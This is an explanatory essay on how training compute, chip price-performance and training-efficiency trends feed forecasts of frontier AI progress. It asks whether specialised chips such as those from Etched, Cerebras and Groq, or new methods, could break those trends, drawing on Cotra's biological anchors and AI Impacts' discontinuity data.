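# Could specialised chips or cheaper training methods overturn forecasts of frontier AI progress?

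## What it costs to train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models by running calculations over text, images and other data for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI scaling*, a page from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI. More calculation in training has generally produced more capable models, so people who forecast AI progress often start from computing power. They measure how fast it has grown, how fast its price has fallen and how fast training methods have become more efficient, and they extend those trends into the future.

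Such a forecast could be badly wrong if a company designed a chip that did the same work for a tenth of the money, or if researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. Either event might be a trend break, meaning a change large and sudden enough to fall outside the range that past growth rates imply, or it might be the kind of advance that has happened several times before and is already reflected in those rates. To tell which, we need to know what goes into the cost of a training run.

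### From parameters to FLOP

Most frontier language models are Transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. After the last block, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all of this computation consists of multiplying the lists by big tables of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives its dimensions as 126 blocks, 16,384 numbers per token, and a feed-forward step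 that widens each list to 53,248 numbers before shrinking it again.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, and a rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, explains. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP.

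Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The rule leaves out the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text, but this makes little difference for this model. For a training sequence of 8,192 tokens, the rule gives about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ in its benchmark of the model. The gap would widen with much longer texts.

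Many recent models need a larger adjustment because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. The rule counts only these active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If every parameter had been active, the figure would have been about thirty times higher, and above Llama's.

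### From FLOP to dollars

Companies train models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An accelerator's peak speed, measured in FLOP/s, is the number of FLOP it could do each second without any delays. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training.

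Real workloads run well below the peak because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and software adds further delays. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak that a workload achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for the training of Llama 3.1. Smaller developers often do worse. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a measured average of 21% for a model that took about 250,000 chip-hours and €500,000 to train.

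Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the pieces together in one formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful FLOP each second, so the model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 96 billion chip-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 converts this to 26.7 million chip-hours. Meta used 16,384 chips, which would take a little over two months to do this without interruption. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for the model, so average utilisation over the whole job was probably nearer 35% than 40%.

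At $2 per chip-hour, 26.7 million hours cost $53 million. Epoch AI, which spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life instead of assuming rental, estimates about $50 million for the same model. Its estimates for other models, in 2023 dollars, are $2 million for GPT-3 (2020), $40 million for GPT-4 (2023) and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

Any dollar figure for a training run has a large margin of error, because chip rents change quickly, even for ageing chips, and price indexes disagree. H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures that the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The same training run on the same chips would therefore have cost about 50% more in August than in January. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, from Asianet Newsable,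 reports that the cloud company Nebius announced an on-demand rate of $4.50 from October. For the B200, the H100's successor, Silicon Data's figures imply a rise of perhaps 15% by August, whereas an index quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* showed a rise of 120% by the autumn.

### Where a better chip or a better method enters

A better chip changes the peak speed, utilisation or price per chip-hour in the formula, while a better training method changes the number of FLOP. The table shows how some changes of each kind would affect the Llama run.

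| Change to the Llama 3.1 405B run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3 an hour, 40% utilisation | 26.7 million | $80 million |
| Same, but 20% utilisation | 53.4 million | $160 million |
| B200 at $5.65 an hour, 40% utilisation | 11.7 million | $66 million |
| H100 as in the first row, with a method that needs half the FLOP | 13.3 million | $40 million |

The cost of a training run depends on a chip's speed per dollar, so the B200 row shows a much smaller saving than the chip's peak speed suggests. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, uses a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the B200 in its calculations, almost 2.3 times the H100's. But the B200 also rents for nearly 1.9 times as much, so the run is only 17% cheaper. Nebius's rates, $8.50 for the B200 and $4.50 for the H100, give the same 17% saving.

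When a company buys its chips, the corresponding measure is price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar of chip price. It differs from the rental figure because rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. When demand for chips exceeds supply, as it did in 2026, a chip's owner can keep much of the benefit of a better design, leaving little for the company that rents the chip.

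A promising chip design can fall short because of low utilisation. If an engineer doubles a chip's arithmetic units but not its memory bandwidth (the number of bytes per second it can move between memory and arithmetic units), its peak speed doubles. But a workload already limited by memory bandwidth takes as long as before, so utilisation halves. The same problem applies to custom chips, also known as ASICs, which are accelerators designed for one company's workloads or one narrow class of models. Their makers hope for higher speed per dollar on the chosen workload, but a specification sheet shows only the peak speed.

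A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach the same capability. It is hard to measure mainly because the models being compared must be equally capable. Trinity Large used about a thirtieth of the FLOP of a model that ran all its parameters on every token, but this is not an efficiency gain of thirty, because the two models would not be equally capable. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute efficiency gain. If a method introduced after Llama 3.1 had a gain of 3, a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with that method would count as 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, measured against the older method.

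Turning the cost formula around shows what a given budget buys:

effective compute = budget × FLOP per dollar × compute efficiency gain

On H100s rented at $3 an hour and run at 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A chip that doubles this number and a method that halves the compute needed would both double the training a dollar buys. But someone has to manufacture and install the chip, whereas a method can run on hardware already in place. Researchers disagree about how large the gains from methods have been.

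Some advances depend on both chips and training methods. The H100's peak speed doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but developers can use that speed only if they find a way to train with less precise numbers without making the model worse. Shorter number formats have helped a good deal over the past decade. Epoch AI judges in *What you need to know about AI chips* that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, when formats were already down to 8 or 4 bits and had little room to shrink further.

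### What the sum covers

The rule of six describes pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict large amounts of data. In post-training, developers train the model further for particular skills and behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and software reinforces the attempts that succeed. Inference, which is running a trained model to produce output, needs only the forward pass. That takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so producing 47 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take as much arithmetic as its pre-training did.

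Pre-training, inference and reinforcement learning use chips differently. In pre-training, a chip works on many tokens at once. In inference, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch parameters from memory again for each step, so its arithmetic units often sit idle. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, their main text assumes 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, which suggests how little outsiders know about this stage. At 5% utilisation, a FLOP costs eight times as much as at 40%. A company that shifts its effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore spend far more while using about the same number of FLOP. The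 shift also means that a chip that is good at inference can help with training.

In EngGPT2, post-training took about 4,000 of the 250,000 chip-hours. The project was small and conventional, so its proportions are weak evidence of how frontier companies divide their computing, and those companies publish no such breakdown.

The sum also leaves out everything a company computes before the final run, such as trial runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of it. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%, over periods of about a year ending in 2025. Denain and Wu warn that this is thin evidence, because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide. On the OpenAI figure, a tenfold fall in the cost of the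 final run would cut the research compute bill by less than a tenth, unless the same saving also applied to the experiments. Salaries add to the cost as well. Epoch AI put staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, hardware at 47–67% and energy at 2–6%.

### How fast the quantities have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, supplies the growth rates that many forecasts extend:

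- Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months.
- The price-performance of AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023.
- The cost of training has grown about 3.5 times a year.

If training compute grows fivefold in a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, spending has to grow by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5 for growth in cost. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and one quarter from more compute per dollar.

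The agreement is weak evidence because the series cover different periods and the error bars are wide. The compute series starts in 2020. The price-performance series uses sales from 2023 to the end of 2025, and it was nearly flat until mid-2024 before roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The dashboard attaches no dates to the cost figure. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives an older estimate, that costs had grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2016 at cloud rental prices. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for compute, and its analysis of chip prices gives 1.36 to 1.66 times for price-performance. Combining the extremes of these ranges, we find that spending might have grown anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4 times a year. Price-performance here also means peak speed at purchase prices, so it does not reflect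 changes in utilisation or rents.

Part of the fivefold growth comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects it to reach a practical limit of around nine months in about 2027. Beyond that length, developers would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods than by training for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that attributed about 40% of the growth in compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips. Growth in compute could therefore slow without any unexpected change in technology, unless companies buy more chips to make up the difference.

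People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what it implies for forecasts. Some think the growth rates already allow for the next breakthrough, because chips and methods have improved through a long series of them. Others expect specialised chips to raise computing per dollar far faster than 1.49 times a year. A third group expects a new training method to cut the FLOP needed for a given capability so sharply that forecasts based on past efficiency gains will be off by years.

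## The case that past trends already allow for breakthroughs

Forecasters who expect past growth rates to hold argue that a rate measured over several years already includes the effects of breakthroughs made in those years, so adding the next breakthrough to the forecast separately would count it twice.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost. DeepSeek had found a form of attention that needs less memory, improved its mixture of experts, and trained its models to predict several tokens at a time. Epoch AI sees these inventions as part of a trend in which new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. On that view, a forecast that already assumed a threefold gain for the year didn't need to be corrected for R1.

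Suppose routine improvements multiply the price-performance of chips by 1.2 each year for six years, and two inventions during that period each multiply it by a further 1.8. The total gain is 1.2⁶ × 1.8², or about 9.7, equivalent to multiplying by 1.46 each year. Extending that rate for six more years gives another factor of 9.7, which already includes two more inventions of that size. A forecaster who then multiplies by 1.8 for a promising new chip is predicting three inventions in six years, and needs a reason to expect more than the usual number.

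Chips and training methods have already gone through many inventions. Google started using TPUs in 2015. Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step, in 2017. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and then partly to 8-bit ones, and many adopted mixtures of experts. But a data series captures an invention's gains only if it covers the years when the invention arrived and measures what it improved. Epoch AI's current price-performance series begins in 2023, well after TPUs and tensor cores arrived. A series that tracked only 32-bit arithmetic would miss the gains from shorter formats, however far back it went.

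### How forecasters turn compute into dates

The best-known forecast of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her method, called biological anchors, had five steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP/s the activity of a human brain amounts to.
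2. Estimate how much training compute a comparable neural network would need with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement each year as training methods improve.
4. Project how much compute the largest spender could buy, which is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar.
5. Find the probability, for each year, that the compute on offer exceeds the requirement.

The second step was the most speculative. Cotra combined six ways of estimating the requirement, including the computation a brain does in one lifetime and all the computation animals' brains did during evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and that Cotra spent most of her time on it. She gave relatively little time to chip prices, training efficiency and spending. The model gave a 46% chance that enough compute would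 be available by 2050, and her own median was 2050.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected general improvements in silicon, plus a one-time gain of about 6 times within 5 to 10 years from specialising chips for deep learning. Better handling of data movement would supply a factor of about 3, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic a factor of about 2. Adding this gain separately was reasonable because the recent price trend she worked from ran from 2008 to 2018, mostly before designers had specialised chips for neural networks. The H100 has since delivered the 8-bit part, so a forecaster who added the same sixfold gain to today's prices would count some of it twice, which is the error extrapolators warn against.

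Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with superforecasters' answers to related questions in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The table shows halving times as yearly growth rates, and its last column gives later estimates.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
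| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.32 times a year | 1.18 times a year | 1.49 times a year since 2023 |
| Growth in training efficiency | 1.22–1.41 times a year | 1.54 times a year (image recognition only) | About 3 times a year |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $40 million for GPT-4 (2023), $500 million for Grok 4 (2025) |

Many of the superforecasters started from current training costs and added a modest multiplier. GPT-4 passed their 2024 figure a year early. Cotra extended the growth in spending and was wrong by about a factor of two. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives a median date of around 2090. Extending past trends therefore gave better forecasts of spending and chip prices than expecting those trends to fade.

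The forecasts did much worse on training efficiency. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that Cotra's forecast and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it implied that effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, when it actually grew 10.7 times. They assumed efficiency would grow 1.3 times a year, but it grew about 3.0 times. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a revision of Davidson's model, reports a wider gap, about 12 times a year against an assumed 2.5. Correcting those growth rates alone moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from around 2040 to late 2034.

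Cotra's main evidence on efficiency was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The most efficient needed 44 times fewer FLOP than the 2012 model AlexNet to match its accuracy, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks the choice of task misled her, because progress had already slowed on an easy problem like AlexNet's while the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of her underestimate came from the data and one third from her adjustment.

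In 2022 Cotra revised the model and moved her median to 2040. She now thought that the newest chip gave 2–3 times more compute for the money than the one she had used, that large companies paid 2–3 times less than the rental price she had assumed, and that utilisation had risen from about a third to about a half. Together these corrections changed her estimate of the present price of compute by a factor of between 6 and 13.5, which is at least as large as the entire gain she expected from specialised chips.

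Cotra's error is somewhat reassuring for people who extrapolate from past trends, because she underestimated ordinary progress and no unforeseen invention is needed to explain it. But extrapolation depends on knowing the ordinary rate of progress, and in 2020 the best available measurement was off by almost a factor of two a year.

The other two examples don't use the comparison with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, starts from estimates of AI models' time horizons by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The group extends the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could do all the coding at an AI company, and works out how much effective compute that would take.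 It then projects effective compute from the growth of computing power and research effort, and runs its forecasting model many times with different settings.

In this model, better chips are part of the projection of computing power. The group expects growth in computing power to slow as companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. Training efficiency improves through research by people and, increasingly, by AI, with diminishing returns. That research would include the development of any new architecture.

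Epoch AI takes the simplest approach, fitting a growth rate to each measured quantity, and judges that the main trends appear set to continue through 2030. It therefore assumes that chips will keep improving at the measured rate of 1.49 times a year and training efficiency at roughly 3 times a year, with no separate term for new inventions.

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, while the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 5 a year. Longer runs have made up part of the difference, but they are close to their practical limit. For training compute to keep growing at this rate after that, the largest runs' share of the world's AI chips would have to double every year, unless developers got more useful work from each chip. The computing power sold grew by a factor of about 6 in 2023, when ChatGPT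 and GPT-4 set off a rush for hardware, so demand can change these growth rates as sharply as a new chip design can.

### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers broader evidence. It examined how often technologies jump ahead of their trends, using 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers found these trends through their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. Because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, their counts are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate.

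They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity stood at 600 and had been growing by 2 units a year, and five years later an invention took it to 800, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted only discontinuities of more than 10 years, and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

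They found 88 discontinuities of more than 10 years, and 20 of the 38 trends had at least one. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes these events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
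- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Several of these jumps served little economic purpose. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and payload for range. Others came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they could, they immediately beat ships by a factor of four. Grace notes that someone watching both trends could have predicted the similar jump that came with missiles.

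Discontinuities were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts counted 73 of them in 16 such trends. Six other trends tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these had only two discontinuities, neither of them large. This supports extrapolating from past trends. A chip's peak speed is a single feature, which a designer can raise by sacrificing something else, but price-performance on real workloads is much closer to what buyers want, and many companies are already working hard to improve it.

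Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image-recognition error rates, had a discontinuity of more than 10 years' progress. AlexNet, which persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

But ten years' progress is a very large gain in a field that moves this fast. At 1.49 times a year, a chip would have to improve price-performance 54-fold to be ten years early. A chip that was ten times better would be less than six years ahead of the trend, so the study would not count it. For training methods, which improve threefold a year, being ten years early would require a gain of about 59,000 times. The study is good evidence against enormous leaps, but it provides little evidence about tenfold gains, which would be enough to upset a forecast.

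Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is often followed by faster progress, and a one-off correction to the forecast would then be too small.

### Has a break already happened?

Alexander sees only two changes in AI's growth trends so far. The compute used in training runs started growing faster around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and time horizons started growing faster around 2024. The second change came with test-time compute, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Alexander considers this change too small to matter much for Cotra's model, which spans many orders of magnitude and did not measure time horizons.

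*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* takes the opposite view. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It argues that test-time compute made up much of the difference, and that this was the kind of shift Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Cotra's forecast, had warned that extrapolation would miss. A commenter on the essay defends Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it gave about two years of progress nearly for free and left the long-run relationship between compute and capability much as it was.

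The evidence since then counts somewhat against the idea of a one-time bonus. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That pace has lasted two years. Forecasts of compute and chip prices did not need to change, but a forecast of capabilities fitted to the years before 2024 would have underestimated progress.

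How much this matters depends on which stretch of the trend a forecaster extends. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ran its model with his own settings and got 2029 for fully automated coding, assuming that time horizons would grow at an accelerating rate. The model gave 2034 with steady exponential growth, and 2030 with steady growth at the faster pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo suspected that the recent pace would not last, because it came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain.

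### How well the argument holds

Most of the growth in Epoch AI's price-performance series came from a single change of chip generation, so the series can't show how often such jumps happen. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By that rule, a trend measured from 2023 to 2025 would continue only to the end of 2028, but Epoch AI extends its trends to 2030. The trend in training compute, measured since 2020, would continue to about 2032.

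Extrapolators can cite older price data in reply. Cotra noted that an earlier, faster trend in price-performance had continued through more than one change in the type of hardware, and her forecast of a 1.32-fold annual improvement was just below the range Epoch AI now considers plausible. This argument is reasonable for chips but not for training efficiency, where the older data were badly misleading.

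The price-performance series also depends heavily on Nvidia, whose release dates and profit margins shape it. That makes it a poor guide to what many competing designs would do, and people who expect specialised chips to break the trend say that designs are now diverging. Extrapolators answer that the series tracks what the average dollar spent on AI chips buys. If a new chip were ten times better value and took 5% of spending, the average would rise by 45%, less than it rises in a normal year. But a break at the frontier might not show in the average. A company that did all its training on the new chip would get the full tenfold improvement, and a forecast of the most capable model depends on that company's costs.

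Rare jumps are a harder problem for this argument, because a short data series will almost certainly not contain one. In AI Impacts' data, a typical trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years, yet these jumps supplied 16% of all progress on a logarithmic scale. A trend measured in a period without jumps would therefore understate the long-run rate. Applying that share to chip price-performance raises the estimated growth from 1.49 to about 1.61 times a year, which is still inside Epoch AI's range of 1.36 to 1.66. The average correction is small, even though the data were chosen to include jumps, but it would be unnecessary in most decades and far too small in the few when a jump occurs.

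Some forecasters accept this and widen the range around their central estimate. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised Cotra's model for using single fixed values for inputs such as the price of compute instead of distributions that change over time. Kokotajlo has considered giving new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. AI Impacts' rate of about 0.1% a year is little help in estimating that chance, because it applies to leaps of a century or more of progress, and people who expect a break in chips or training methods expect much smaller leaps.

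## The case that specialised chips will break the trend

People who expect a break from hardware argue that any of several very different kinds of chip might now improve much faster than GPUs have. A chip engineer and a policy researcher set out this argument in detail in 2026. It has four premises:

1. Forecasters mostly track peak speed. Well-tuned workloads reach only 35–50% of it and others 10–20%, so a company can gain a lot of useful computing without any change in the peak.
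2. Chip designs are diverging. Some chips now hold a whole model in memory on the processor itself, some do arithmetic inside the memory, and some have a single model built into their circuits.
3. The usual measurements cannot compare these designs. Forecasters measure bandwidth by the speed of the memory stacked beside a GPU. Groq's chips have no such memory, so they score zero, yet they move data at 150 terabytes per second (TB/s), many times faster than a GPU.
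4. Each design has its own bottleneck. Groq needs a great many chips to hold a large model, Cerebras depends on how many wafer-sized chips its manufacturer can produce, and GPUs leave much of their arithmetic idle. A design can improve suddenly when someone removes its bottleneck, and past progress in GPUs gives no hint of when that will happen.

The two researchers conclude that a single trend line fitted to GPUs will mislead forecasters. They want them to model each chip design separately, asking what limits it and what would happen without that limit. They also expect AI to speed up chip design, which would make specialised designs more attractive.

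Utilisation can still improve. Nvidia's Rubin CPX system, for instance, uses one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, so that each group can suit its task. But in pre-training the possible gain is limited. Going from 40% to 100% utilisation would give 2.5 times as much computing, equal to about 2.3 years of progress at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year, and it could happen only once.

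A measurement problem also does not mean that the trend has broken. A buyer can run the same model on any two systems and compare the cost per token at the same speed and quality. A forecast of that cost would still apply after a change of hardware, if someone collected the data.

The researchers concede that extending a single trend may not cause large errors before 2028, because they expect GPU-based designs to stay dominant until then. Epoch AI's projections run to 2030, so the argument would affect only about the last two years of them, though a forecast for the late 2030s is much more vulnerable to it. Because the researchers do not estimate how large or how likely a jump would be, their argument is a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its central date.

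In 2024 Etched, a start-up that designs inference chips, gave an economic reason to expect faster progress than before. It put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million. Before ChatGPT, by its estimate, the whole market for running Transformers was worth about $50 million, so nobody could recover the cost of a chip that did nothing else. Once a company spends $10 billion on running a model, a 1% saving is worth $100 million, enough to pay for the project. If Etched is right, most past growth in price-performance happened when such specialised chips made no commercial sense. Companies now have a reason to try them, but how much the chips can save depends on how much a GPU wastes.

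### More arithmetic on each chip

A GPU can run almost any program, which takes a lot of circuitry. Etched tried to show how much by counting transistors. A circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total takes about 10,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 such circuits each, so these circuits use about 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or about 3.3%. Etched proposed to remove most of the control circuitry and use the space for more arithmetic circuits.

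The calculation overstates what a designer can gain. Many of the other transistors store numbers or carry them to the arithmetic units, and a chip for Transformers needs those transistors too. Heat also limits the gain. In a July statement, Etched (2026) named power and memory as the two bottlenecks and explained that heat makes chips slow down before they reach their peak speed. On a chip limited by heat, extra arithmetic units help only if each operation also uses less energy.

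Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are milder versions of the same idea. Their designers left out the graphics hardware and built the chips around large grids of multipliers. Both chips can still train and run many kinds of neural network, but they are inefficient at other kinds of computing, and users have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. OpenAI has now designed its own accelerator, Jalapeño. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports gains in efficiency and throughput over Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

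Designers can also fit more arithmetic onto a chip by using shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory. The Dutch start-up Euclyd says its chip package peaks at 8 quadrillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers and 32 quadrillion with 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers reduce accuracy, more so in training than in inference. GPUs already use 8-bit and 4-bit formats, so a specialised chip gains little advantage over them this way unless it uses even shorter numbers.

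### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

AI chips use two main kinds of fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor and holds a lot of data. SRAM sits on the processor and is much faster, but it takes up far more space per byte. A GPU keeps a model's parameters in HBM. According to *Hardwired*, a 2026 essay on chip design, modern accelerators use roughly 90% of their energy to move data.

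A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a one-byte (8-bit) number, takes up 70 gigabytes (GB), and a chip has to read all of it from memory to produce one token. A chip with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about that of Nvidia's B200, can do this 8,000 ÷ 70 = 114 times a second, so a single user gets at most 114 tokens a second. At that rate the chip performs 2 × 70 billion × 114, or 1.6 × 10¹³, FLOP each second, which is less than 1% of the B200's 16-bit peak.

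Companies reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch. But it also has to read a separate cache for each user, which stores the data the attention step needs from that conversation. Etched's figures for a 70-billion-parameter model imply a cache of about 0.57 GB for a conversation of 2,175 tokens, and so about 26 GB for one of 100,000 tokens. A B200 has about 192 GB of memory for the parameters and all the caches. The table gives the upper limits that bandwidth sets in three cases.

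| Users served at once | Length of each conversation | Data read for each step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 70 GB | 114 | 114 |
| 127 | 2,175 tokens | 142 GB | 56 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 100,000 tokens | 175 GB | 46 | 180 |

When a GPU serves 127 short conversations at once instead of one, each user waits about twice as long for a token, but the GPU produces over sixty times as many tokens in total. Its arithmetic units do useful work at about 44% of their 16-bit peak. A specialised chip that looks a hundred times better than a GPU serving one person may therefore be only a few times better than a busy one. Long conversations restore much of the specialised chip's advantage, because the GPU has room for only four at a time and its total output falls sharply.

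In 2024 Etched denied that memory was the main limit. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a batch that combines one user's 2,048-token prompt with the next token for 127 other users involves far more arithmetic for each byte read from memory. Etched calculated that Nvidia's H200 would need 6.8 quadrillion FLOP/s to keep up with its memory on this workload. The H200 has about one quadrillion. On these numbers, a chip that could do much more arithmetic per second would be much faster.

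But Etched assumed 16 tokens of prompt for every token of answer. The long chains of reasoning that models began to write later that year shift work back towards memory. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, also need large caches. Majestic Labs, an Israeli start-up, has made the opposite bet and designed a server with 128 terabytes of non-HBM memory. How much a specialised design saves depends on how people use models, which can change faster than a company can develop a chip.

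### Keeping the whole model on the chip

Cerebras makes each of its chips from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of separate chips. *Hardwired* lists the SRAM on each Cerebras chip as 44 GB. Two of these chips could hold the 70 GB of parameters in the example, with 18 GB left for caches. That is enough for about thirty short conversations, but not for a single conversation of 100,000 tokens. With 16-bit parameters the model would need four chips, and a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would need 23.

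An ordinary-sized chip holds much less SRAM. If each one held half a gigabyte, storing the 70-billion-parameter model would take 140 chips and storing the trillion-parameter one would take 2,000, not counting the memory needed to process prompts. Groq faces this problem because its chips also rely on SRAM. Groq's and Cerebras's chips can both run many different models, so customers mainly give up memory capacity. Cerebras's chips can also train models.

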